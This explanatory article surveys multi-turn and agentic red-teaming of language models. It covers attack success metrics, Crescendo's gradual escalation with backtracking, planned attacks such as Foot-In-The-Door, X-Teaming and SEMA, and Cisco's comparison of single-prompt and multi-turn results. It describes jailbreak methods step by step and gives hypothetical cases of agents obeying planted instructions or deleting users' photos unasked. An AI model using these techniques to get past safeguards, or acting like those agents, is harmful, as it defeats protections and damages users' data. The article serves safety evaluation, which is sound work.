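# Multi-turn and agentic red-teaming: testing AI systems beyond the single prompt

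## What single-prompt tests measure and what conversations and agents add

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", and *STAR* (2024), a paper on one such process for language models, applies the definition to both single attempts and extended dialogues. In practice, testers have relied mainly on single attempts, sending a model one message, scoring its reply, and starting a new conversation for the next message. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, describe this as the typical way to evaluate a model's safety training, although people mostly use these models in conversation. Many models now also run as agents, calling tools in a loop and acting on the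 results.

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between replies to steer the model. In this second stage, the model learns to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role or a story, some put it in a cipher or a rarely used language, and some append a string of symbols found by a search algorithm.

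At first, red-teamers wrote most of their attacks by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used such attacks to find, measure and try to reduce harmful outputs, and released 38,961 of the attacks for others to study. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) had automated the work some months earlier. In its method, a language model writes the test cases, the target (the model under test) answers them, and a classifier predicts whether each answer is harmful. The classifier can be as simple as a few lines of code that look for a social security number in the output. The program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded is called the judge.

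The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted objectives that the judge counts as achieved. Its meaning depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe four common kinds: a list of refusal phrases, a safety classifier, a language model with scoring instructions, and a human annotator. In their example, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a car that runs on pizza and adds that the story is false. The phrase list counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal phrase, but a human annotator may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to the difference between whether the model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm. Interpreting an ASR requires knowing which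 of these the judge assessed.

### How a single-turn suite works

A single-turn test sends one prompt with no earlier conversation and scores the one reply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a standard suite of this kind after counting at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, which left the attacks in those papers impossible to compare. Their suite starts from a list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that come with an image. Each is a short description of something that most reasonable people would not want a public model to do. A run then has three steps:

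1. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more test cases, each of them a prompt.
2. The target answers each test case. It always picks the likeliest next token (a word or fragment of a word), so the same prompt should give the same reply, and it stops at 512 tokens.
3. A classifier compares the reply with the behaviour and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

For a behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ that produces test cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a target $f$ and a judge $c$, the score is

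$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y).$$

The simplest method uses the behaviour itself as the prompt, with $N$ set to 1, so the suite consists of a list of requests and a list of verdicts.

The judge in this suite tends to count replies as compliant. When the behaviour is writing a certain malicious program, a reply with broken code still counts as a success if the model was clearly trying. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its skill, since otherwise an unskilled model would look safe. They also checked candidate classifiers against difficult cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies.

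All this makes the measurement cheap and repeatable. Two laboratories can run the same behaviours with the same judge and reply length and compare their results, and a developer can rerun the suite after every change to a model. Tests that involve conversation lose much of this advantage.

Some attack methods in HarmBench take several attempts. In PAIR, an attacker model (a language model that automatically writes the attack messages) reads the target's reply to its last prompt and drafts a better one. PAIR is therefore an adaptive attack, which changes in response to what the target does, whereas a static attack is fixed before the test. But the target receives each draft as a fresh prompt, with no memory of the earlier ones. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) classify such "iterative" attacks as multi-turn, while noting that they track only earlier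 versions of one prompt and make little use of conversational history. It is clearer to class PAIR as adaptive but single-turn, and to call an attack multi-turn only if it spreads its objective over several turns of one conversation, where a turn is a message to the target and its reply.

### The empty history

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the target's reply at turn $t$ as

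$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $M$ is the target, $q_t$ is the message at turn $t$, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history, meaning all the earlier messages and replies $(q_1, r_1), \dots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$ in order. (Any standing instructions from the operator count as part of $M$.) At the first turn there is no history, so

$$r_1 = M(q_1 \mid \varnothing).$$

A single-turn test samples only the case $H = \varnothing$. The $f(x_i)$ in the HarmBench formula is $M(x_i \mid \varnothing)$, so a suite of ten thousand prompts samples $q$ ten thousand times at a single value of $H$. Adding more prompts, or more ingenious ones, widens the coverage of $q$ without changing $H$. Even a perfectly accurate ASR from such a suite gives no direct information about how the target answers the same prompt on turn six.

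A long prompt cannot stand in for a conversation history, because in a conversation the target's own replies become part of what it reads next, and the tester cannot know them in advance. HarmBench has 100 "contextual" behaviours that supply background material along with the request. These test a richer prompt, but they contain nothing that the target itself wrote earlier in the exchange.

A fixed list of prompts cannot cover every possible conversation. If a tester has just 100 candidate messages for each turn, a single-turn test of all of them takes 100 prompts. Five-turn conversations allow $100^5$, or ten billion, sequences, without counting variation in the replies. A multi-turn test therefore has to search, and its result depends on the search budget, which is the number of turns, retries, restarts and strategies the attacker may use. An attacker can fix the whole sequence of messages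 in advance or write each message in response to the last reply. Crescendo, which gradually leads a conversation from harmless questions towards its objective, adapts to the replies.

A history can matter in at least two ways, which call for different judges. First, it can change how the model takes the next message. Zhang and colleagues describe early turns that establish a benign setting and get the model to accept parts of a framing, so that a request it would have refused at the outset now looks like the next step in shared work. The final reply is then harmful on its own, and a judge who reads only $r_t$ can catch it. Second, the replies can be harmful together even though no single one is, as when someone splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts and assembles the answers afterwards. Only a judge who reads the whole of $H_t$ has a chance of catching this.

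*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary earlier work in a session, unrelated to safety, can also make a model safer. If so, a test with an empty history can make a model look either more or less safe than it would be later in a session.

### What an agent adds

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe an agent as a language model with three additions: a way to take in material from its surroundings, a way to act through tools, and a memory that keeps state between interactions. The loop runs as follows. The user sets a task. The model writes a tool call, for example a search of a mailbox. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads. The model then writes its next call, and so on until it reports back. In symbols, with $a_k$ for the $k$-th call,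 $o_k$ for its result, and $s_k$ for the state of the files, accounts and other things within reach,

$$a_k = M(H_{k-1}), \qquad (o_k, s_k) = W(s_{k-1}, a_k),$$

where $W$ stands for the environment, $H_0$ already holds the user's task, and $H_k$ is $H_{k-1}$ with the pair $(a_k, o_k)$ added. The full record of messages, calls and results is the trajectory.

Two of these symbols have no counterpart in a chat. The results $o_k$ may contain text from strangers, such as an email, a product review or a web page. The state $s_k$ persists whatever the agent says next. A filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but Li, Fung and colleagues point out that nobody can filter a file deletion or a payment after the fact. They also note that a model may decline to describe malware and still run the command that downloads it. A judge who reads only the agent's final message would miss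 the download. Many agent tests therefore use a state check, a program that determines success by inspecting what changed in the environment.

A harmless example shows how the pieces combine. An agent manages a user's email and files, and it must never destroy the last copy of anything without asking. The user's holiday photos are in a shared folder and attached to some old emails, and anything the agent deletes goes first to a recycle bin. The user sends three messages. The first asks the agent to delete the shared folder, the second to delete old emails with large attachments, and the third to empty the bin. Each request is routine, and carrying out any one or two of them from the original state leaves the photos recoverable, but carrying out all three in that order destroys them.

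A single-turn test that resets the mailbox before each message would pass this agent on all three messages. It would probably also pass the agent on a direct request to destroy every copy of the photos, because the rule obviously applies there and the agent stops to ask. On the real third turn, the agent's last reply reports that the bin is empty, as the user requested. Only a judge with the whole trajectory, or a state check that looks for the photos at the end of the afternoon, would detect the failure.

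One instruction can set off dozens of tool calls, so an agent test with a single user message may still test very different behavior from a single-turn test. However, *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* observes that agent safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with tools, run each task in isolation at the start of a session, so the agent has tools but no earlier conversation.

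To avoid running such tests on live accounts, testers use a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's actions should have no effect outside the test. Before OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025, outside testers had access to the open internet but sometimes built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate an attack safely. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) acknowledges that because the testers had to avoid real harm, their findings may not capture the worst that could happen.

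### Three different failures

The same system card sorts an agent's risks by which party is "misaligned" (working against the interests at stake): the user, the website or the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, as summarised by the OECD, also lists misuse and indirect prompt injection separately. This matters for testing because the right behaviour differs in each case, as the photos example again illustrates.

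In direct misuse, a user asks the agent to do something harmful. For example, a spiteful housemate borrows the laptop and tells the agent to delete the owner's photos. The agent should refuse, and a test can count how often it does.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads. For example, the owner asks for a summary of the morning's newsletters, and one newsletter contains text instructing any AI that processes it to delete the owner's photos. Refusing the whole job would be safe but would leave the owner without a summary. The agent should finish the summary and ignore the planted instruction, so a good test has to score both, as AgentDojo does with its simulated workplaces.

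The remaining failure is a harmful action that nobody asked for. For example, a user says the disk is full and asks the agent to free some space, and the agent deletes the user's photos. There is no attacker, so an "attack success" rate does not strictly apply, and a tester has to infer from an ordinary request what the user would never have accepted.

Sources define the boundary of this last category differently. OpenAI includes simple slips, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, exclude slips, such as when an agent that understood the task clicks "Delete" by mistake. They include only cases in which the agent works in a coordinated way towards a harmful outcome the user did not intend. They argue that better perception and more accurate clicking will eliminate slips but may not stop agents from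 misreading what the user wants. To distinguish slips from misreadings, they examine the reasoning the agent writes out as it works, though they acknowledge that this text may not reflect how the model reached its action. The broader definition is more natural from the perspective of a user whose photos have been deleted.

Jones and colleagues also count sequences of harmless-looking steps that lead to an unsafe result, as in the afternoon of three chores. If the user had forgotten where the copies were, nobody asked for the harm, but if a spiteful housemate typed the same three messages, it was direct misuse. The trajectories are identical. A state check can show that the photos are gone, but the type of failure depends on facts about the people involved, which a test designer has to fix in advance.

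### The kinds of evidence

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one proves much less because another attacker, or the same attacker with a larger budget, might have succeeded. A high attack success rate over a long conversation does not show that the conversation caused the failures unless researchers have also tested the same objectives on the same model with single prompts and a comparable number of attempts.

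| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Automated attackers that escalate over a conversation | Can a program reach, over several turns, objectives that the target refuses when asked outright? |
| The same models under one prompt and over many turns | How much of the difference comes from the conversation itself? |
| Measurements inside the model during an attack | What changes in the model's internal processing as the history grows? |
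| Simulated environments for agents | How often does an agent carry out a harmful task or follow a planted instruction, judging by its actions? |
| Adaptive attackers against agents | Does a defence that stops a static attack still work once the attacker adjusts to it? |
| Human testers and public competitions | What do people find that automated attackers miss? |
| Studies of judging and counting | How far does an ASR depend on the judge and the budget? |
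| Retraining on the attacks found | Does the repair carry over to attacks outside the training set? |
| Tests by developers and public institutes, with their incidents | How do systems close to release behave, and does the sandbox hold? |

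## Experiments with automated attackers that escalate over a conversation

Researchers usually compare new multi-turn attacks with Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and presented at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in 2025. The attacker only needs to be able to send the target messages. The attack opens with a general question related to the objective, which the target has no reason to refuse. Each later message asks for slightly more, where possible by referring to something the target has just written. To obtain misinformation, for instance, the attacker asks for an overview of a topic, then for the views of people on one side, then for those views rearranged as an article. By then the target has already written the false claim, so the attacker never has to state it.

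If the target refuses, the attacker backtracks by deleting both the refused message and the refusal, then trying a different message. Some chat products make this easy by letting users edit and resend an earlier message. Because the failed exchange never enters the conversation history $H_{t-1}$, the attacker can keep testing how large a step the target will accept.

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand, on ten tasks and seven models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and LLaMA-3 70b. The tasks ranged from a drug recipe to a story with a knife fight. With at most four attempts at each task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model. In two of the 69, a filter on Gemini's output intervened, and they confirmed the success through an API without that filter. They had also invented the method, so the result is weak evidence of how hard a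 less practised attacker would find it.

### The automated version, step by step

Their program, Crescendomation, automates the attack and is part of PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming toolkit. In their experiments GPT-4 plays both the attacker model and all the judges. One run goes as follows:

1. The attacker model reads the objective, a description of the Crescendo method and some examples of successful attacks. It writes the next message, along with a summary of the target's last reply for its own notes.
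2. The program adds the message to the target's history and collects the reply.
3. A refusal judge decides whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the program deletes the message from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's notes, marked as refused, and returns to step 1. It does this at most ten times in a run.
4. If there was no refusal, the main judge compares the reply with the objective. It returns a yes or no, a percentage for how much of the task the reply completes, and an explanation.
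5. A secondary judge reads that explanation and can reverse the verdict.
6. The verdict goes into the attacker's notes, and the next round begins.

The secondary judge deals with cases where GPT-4 agreed that a reply completed the task but marked it as unsuccessful because the content broke safety rules.

The stopping rule is less clear. Russinovich and colleagues describe a cycle that continues until the attack succeeds, but their published algorithm includes only caps, which default to ten rounds per run and ten independent runs per task. A deleted message still counts as a round in that algorithm. The ambiguity affects the length of a run more than its score, because a run counts as successful if the judge accepts any reply in it.

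### A harmless run

Suppose a kitchen shop has a chatbot whose standing instructions list next month's stock, including a kettle called the Heron, and forbid it to name that kettle to customers. The objective is to make the chatbot write the name. If the attacker asks outright in an opening message, the chatbot declines, and a single-turn test records a pass. (The percentages below are invented.)

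The attacker starts by asking how the shop names its kettles. The chatbot answers that every kettle is named after a water bird and mentions the Teal and the Grebe. The refusal judge finds no refusal, and the main judge scores progress at 10%. The attacker keeps the exchange and plans to get the chatbot to list the kettles next.

The attacker asks for a table of the kettles with their sizes. The chatbot gives a table with two rows and adds that a larger kettle arrives next month. Progress is now 30%, and the attacker decides to ask about the larger kettle.

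The attacker asks what that model is called, and the chatbot says it cannot share the name. The refusal judge flags this as a refusal, so the program removes the exchange from the chatbot's history. The attacker's notes still show that the direct question failed, and it decides to return to the table.

In the fourth round, which is only the third message the chatbot receives, the attacker asks it to add the new arrival to its table in the same format. The chatbot fills in the row, including the name. The main judge finds the name in the reply but marks the attempt as a failure because the shop had forbidden it. The secondary judge changes the verdict to success because of this contradiction.

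For an objective this simple, a few lines of code that search for the word "Heron" would be a better judge than either model.

### Results on models of 2024

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with four other attacks on 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The first was PAIR, the adaptive single-turn method from the previous section. The second, many-shot jailbreaking, fills one very long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The third, the Contextual Interaction Attack, writes a set of preliminary questions in one go and asks them before the real request. *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fourth, which is also a multi-turn method. GPT-4 was the attacker model for every method that needed one, and the same judges scored all the results. The table gives the average ASR and the share of tasks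 on which at least one run succeeded.

| Method | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

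Russinovich and colleagues summarise this as a lead of 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These figures express each gap as a share of Crescendo's average, so a gap of 16.2 points out of 56.2 becomes 29%. In percentage points, the lead is 16.2 to 34.2 on GPT-4 and 40.2 to 58.6 on Gemini Pro.

Crescendo's lead over most rivals also shrinks when every method gets ten tries. On Gemini Pro, the Contextual Interaction Attack's average attack success rate is barely half of Crescendo's, but it succeeds at least once on 92% of the tasks. Crescendo's lead over Chain of Attack does not shrink, but that comparison is not quite equal because Chain of Attack ran in its default form, which already makes parallel attempts, while the other methods had ten separate runs.

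Ten restarts with deleted refusals represent a determined attacker fairly well but an ordinary customer poorly. One confirmed success proves that a failure exists and that a program can reach it in ten rounds. The 98% figure is a share of preselected objectives pursued with a fixed budget, so it doesn't estimate how often users would meet such replies. Researchers would need a sample of real conversations to estimate that. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that their comparison of multi-turn attacks is not an absolute measure of a model's safety.

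Some successes did not depend on the conversation. Russinovich and colleagues recorded the fewest turns the program needed to succeed at each of their own 15 tasks against each of five models. In 13 of the 75 combinations of task and model, it needed only one turn. For example, four of the models wrote an article calling climate change a hoax in reply to the opening message. A single-turn test with the right wording could have found those failures. The program needed ten turns to get a sexually explicit scene from Claude 3, and it never got one from GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2.

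The value of backtracking varied in the same way. Without it, the program still got GPT-4 to write a false political article every time, but struggled to get an extremist manifesto. Doubling the rounds to 20 made up only part of the loss.

These models are now old, but the method still works on some later ones. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used PyRIT to run 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including gpt-oss-120b. They used a small eight-billion-parameter model as the attacker and allowed only eight turns and two backtracks, but 69.6% of the attacks succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more resistant in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where Crescendo achieved about 24% of its objectives, compared with 74% on the older GPT-4o.

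### Why escalation works

Russinovich and colleagues attribute Crescendo's success to language models' tendency to continue the pattern of recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They tested this idea on LLaMA-2 70b, because its output probabilities are public, and used profanity as the forbidden content.

One experiment used a successful attack with three messages. Message A asks for a short history of English swearing, B for a short history of one swear word, and C for a paragraph using "it". The experiment measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure", which usually leads to compliance, or with "I", which usually opens a refusal, rather than judging whole replies. Message B had a 36.2% chance of success as an opening message and 99.99% after A. Message C had a 17.3% chance after B alone and 99.9% after both A and B.

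They then kept the whole conversation but changed the last request to name the word instead of calling it "it", and the chance of success fell below 1%. The attack therefore needed more than the conversation history. The last request also had to refer to the forbidden thing without naming it, much as the request for one more row in the table leaves out the secret name.

In a further test, they built up the model's reply to B one sentence at a time before sending message C. The chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence, though it dipped when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. It still climbed to 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, which suggests that the effect was cumulative. The experiments make the explanation plausible for LLaMA-2, but they tested only one mild kind of forbidden content and used the first word of a reply as a proxy for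 the rest. Results might differ for a request such as a weapons recipe on another model.

### Attacks that follow a plan

Crescendo lets the attacker model determine how the conversation escalates. Most later methods start from an explicit plan, and they differ in how they create and repair it.

In Chain of Attack, a language model drafts several possible sequences of messages and the program picks the most suitable. As it sends them, the program computes a score for how close each reply is in meaning to the objective. Yang and colleagues expect this score to rise from turn to turn in a successful attack. The program also sends each message to the target with an empty history, to see what the conversation is contributing. If $S(t)$ is the score at turn $t$ with the history and $S_0(t)$ the score without it, the rules are:

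- If $S(t)$ is higher than both $S(t-1)$ and $S_0(t)$, go on to the next turn.
- If $S(t)$ is lower than $S(t-1)$ but $S_0(t)$ is higher than $S(t-1)$, the earlier turns are getting in the way, so go back one.
- In any other case, rewrite the current message.

A reply can be close in meaning to the attacker's goal, and discuss the subject at length, without supplying what the attacker wants, so a separate judge model decides whether the attack has succeeded. On 50 tasks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method succeeded on 28% without feedback from the target and 68% with it. PAIR reached 60% on the same tasks, so the gain from the conversation was fairly modest.

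*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 1966 psychology study in which people who had agreed to display a small road-safety sign became more willing to install a very large one. In the attack, an assistant model writes twelve requests in advance, escalating from a harmless one to the full objective. If the target refuses a request, the program removes it and checks the target's last reply before the refusal. If that reply properly answered its request, the next step was too large, so the assistant model writes an intermediate request. If the reply was evasive, the program points out the mismatch and asks the target to make its answer match the request.

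Across seven models, this method succeeded on average on 94% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another public list, and 91% of 80 objectives from HarmBench. It had three attempts at each and used about 16 messages per objective. The published figures for GPT-4o conflict, with 88% and 84% in the results table but 93% and 90% in the text. The repairs mattered most on the more resistant models. Without them, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 59% on LLaMA-3-8B, but only from 92% to 75% on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

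Weng and colleagues also tested which steps matter most. Keeping only the last few steps of a finished conversation was far more effective than keeping the first few and then jumping straight to step twelve. This fits Crescendo's reliance on small steps, but part of this result has a simpler explanation. The late steps already contain replies nearly as harmful as the objective, so the final request needs to obtain little more. They also found that the average harmfulness of replies rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the last, on a scale of 1 to 5, which they interpret as the model's safety training weakening over time. However, the requests were becoming more harmful too, and a model that simply kept answering would show the same rise.

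ActorBreaker, which some papers call ActorAttack, instead starts from people and things connected with the objective. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) have a language model list these under six headings, such as the objective's creation, distribution and regulation. For the unreleased kettle, they might include the designer, the delivery firm and the body that certifies it as safe. Each becomes the opening subject of a separate conversation that moves gradually towards the objective. The default is three conversations of up to five messages each. When the cap rose from two messages to five, the ASR rose from 41.5% to 78.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 74% to 85.5% on Llama-3-70B.

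X-Teaming divides the work among four components. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, describe them as follows:

- The planner acts first and writes up to 50 plans for each objective. Each plan specifies a persona for the attacker to adopt, a situation, an approach and a sequence of steps. If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.
- The attacker writes each message from the plan, the conversation so far and the latest scores.
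- The verifier scores every reply from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. A 5 ends the attack.
- The prompt optimiser acts only when the score drops. It rewrites the last message up to four times in search of a better score.

With seven turns per conversation, the attack succeeded on 94.3% of objectives against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. Rahman and colleagues say Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a reputation for being nearly immune to single-turn attacks, but the attack succeeded on 96.2% of objectives against it when they allowed ten turns and the full 50 plans. With the same budget, the success rate against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 67.9%. Successful attacks took about four turns, so the larger budget went mainly into trying different plans. Against a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training to resist multi-turn attacks, the success rate was 70.7% with 10 plans and 97.6% with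 40.

GPT-4o served as the verifier, and its scores both steered these attacks and determined which ones counted as successful. A search through dozens of plans for a score of 5 will find some responses that the verifier scored wrongly, along with real failures by the target. Rahman and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with those of HarmBench's classifier and found 84.5% agreement. They also turned X-Teaming's conversations into training data for safer models.

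### Planning in advance or responding to the target

Let $A$ be the attacker model, $y$ the objective and $s_{<t}$ the judge's scores so far. An attacker that responds to the target draws each message from

$$q_t \sim A(\cdot \mid y, H_{t-1}, s_{<t}),$$

whereas one that plans everything in advance draws the whole sequence at once:

$$(q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim A(\cdot \mid y).$$

The first of these is an adaptive attack, and the second is static, although it has many turns. Several of the methods above combine the two. Zhang and colleagues classify the messages in Crescendo and X-Teaming as written during the conversation, and those in Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker as planned, but these last three can also revise a message after a setback. When they compared methods using equal budgets and the same judges, Crescendo ranked first on three of four models.

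The ActorBreaker experiments directly measured how much revising an attack mid-conversation adds. The attacker model first writes the entire conversation before contacting the target, including its guesses at the target's replies. Ren and colleagues reasoned that models with similar training data would answer similarly, so the guesses should often be close enough. Sending these messages unchanged gave an average ASR of 72.7% over five models. When the program could also abandon a conversation if the target didn't know the subject, or soften a message after a refusal, the average rose to 81.2%. The gain was 13 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 on GPT-4o.

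Messages written in response to one model's replies work less reliably on other models. Russinovich and colleagues took questions from successful Crescendo attacks on other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The questions still produced the false political article at least 90% of the time, but almost never produced the manifesto or the explicit scene. Some of them referred to things the new target had not said, much as if a user asked a chatbot to add a row to a table it had never drawn.

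An attacker that responds to the target's replies can be drawn away from its original goal, which *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls intent drift. For example, a chatbot that avoids naming the kettle might start explaining why shops keep launches secret. An attacker that builds on this reply could end up discussing retail marketing, without the chatbot either refusing or revealing the name. *SEMA* therefore trains an attacker model to write all its messages before it sends any, which also greatly reduces the number of possibilities it has to search.

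Training has two stages. Models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, and weaker ones tend to produce sequences that a program cannot read. So the researchers begin the model's output for it with "1.", after which it tends to carry on with a numbered list of messages, and they fine-tune it on the lists it produces. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a group of plans for each objective and the program tries every plan on a practice target. An evaluation model then scores the final reply $r_T$:

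$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Alignment}(r_T, y)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Risk}(r_T) + \mathrm{Detail}(r_T)\bigr].$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Alignment with the objective multiplies the rest, so a detailed and dangerous reply on the wrong subject scores 0. A reply with perfect alignment, a risk of 0.8 and a detail score of 0.6 scores 0.7. If a program can read the plan, that adds a further 1 to the reward, equal to the maximum $R$. Training increases the probability of plans whose reward is above their group's average.

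Feng and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.1% on AdvBench across three target models, with one attempt per objective. An attacker can evidently succeed often without reading any replies, perhaps because a planned message can ask the target to continue "the table above" whatever the table contains. However, the targets were mostly small models, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had also been the practice target.

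With a static sequence, every model receives the same messages, so testers can compare results almost as easily as those from a single-turn suite. Russinovich and colleagues doubt that a fixed collection can represent attacks like theirs, in which each message depends on the last reply, and propose running the attacking program against each new model instead. That makes the test harder for each model, but the models no longer receive the same messages.

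## The same models tested with one prompt and over many turns

The largest published comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn tests is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco's AI security research team. It covers 15 closed models (models that outsiders can use but not download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations.

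The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% on single prompts to 24.7% on multi-turn attacks, and the rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. Anthropic's Claude models scored between 2.2% and 3.6% on single prompts and between 11.2% and 16.2% on multi-turn attacks, where Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the Claude models. Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell from 34.1% to 7.9%, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models.

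In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, into guardrails and monitoring, and says the findings are meant to inform products such as AI Defense, a security product it sells. Cisco therefore gains if readers find the gap alarming, which is a good reason to look closely at how it measured the gap.

### Whether the two tests match

All 15 models received the same two banks of prompts through the same test software, so comparisons between models within either test are fairly sound. The cleanest comparison is between xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its optional reasoning mode. Turning reasoning on cut its multi-turn ASR from 88.3% to 43.5% and its single-turn ASR from 34.2% to 24.0%.

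Comparing the single-prompt results with the multi-turn results is less reliable. Conley and Chang never say that the single prompts and the conversations pursue the same objectives, and their category labels suggest that they don't. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among the single prompts, while murder, prompt extraction and branded content were among the highest in the conversations. The team also chose prompts partly because they tended to succeed, and many of the single prompts already disguise the request, for example by paraphrase or impersonation, so GPT-5.4's 2.7% is not its failure rate on plain requests.

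Amazon's published results could mean that the Nova models resist persistent attacks well. They could equally mean that the single prompts happened to use disguises that these models were unusually vulnerable to.

### Four explanations for a gap

Suppose that the objectives did match and a gap remained. At least four things could cause it. The kettle shop's chatbot from the last section, which must not name the unreleased Heron, can illustrate them:

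- Context accumulates. By the time the attacker asks for one more row, the chatbot has already written a table of kettles, and it tends to continue what it has written.
- The attacker splits the intent across messages. One message asks which water birds the shop has not used yet and another asks how many letters the new name has. Neither looks like a request for a secret.
- The attacker adapts to the replies. When the chatbot refuses a direct question, the attacker learns to go back to the table.
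- The attacker gets more attempts. A chatbot that gives the name away once in every 20 conversations will probably do so for someone who asks 20 times.

An attacker can split a question, adapt to refusals or try again across separate conversations, each with an empty history. Only attacks that rely on accumulated context need the target model to have access to earlier turns. A gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores therefore does not by itself show that long conversations weaken a model.

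### How much retrying could explain

In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that single-turn scores describe scenarios attackers don't use, because real attackers do not stop at the first refusal. But an attacker who meets a refusal can also open a new conversation and try another single prompt. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

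$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Cisco's data contain about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so five tries is a reasonable starting point. For GPT-5.4, the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is $1-(1-0.0274)^5$, or about 13%. The table shows the same calculation for ten of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Five independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
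| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 3.6% | 16.2% | at most 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 74.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 99.4% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99.5% |

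On these assumptions, retrying could account for the whole gap for Opus 4.6, about four-fifths of it for Gemini 3 Pro and just under half for GPT-5.4. The calculation also comes within a couple of points of Cisco's results for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning. But for the other four models, it predicts far more failures than Cisco observed. At least one assumption must be badly wrong for those models, so the close matches elsewhere may be partly luck.

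One assumption behind the last column is that every objective is equally hard. If objective $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the share of objectives reached within $k$ tries is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$, which cannot exceed the figure calculated from the average probability. In the extreme case, if 2.7% of the prompts always worked on GPT-5.4 and the rest never did, five tries would still give 2.7%. If a tenth of the prompts worked 27% of the time and the rest never did, five tries would give about 8%. The figures in the last column are therefore upper limits for blind retrying.

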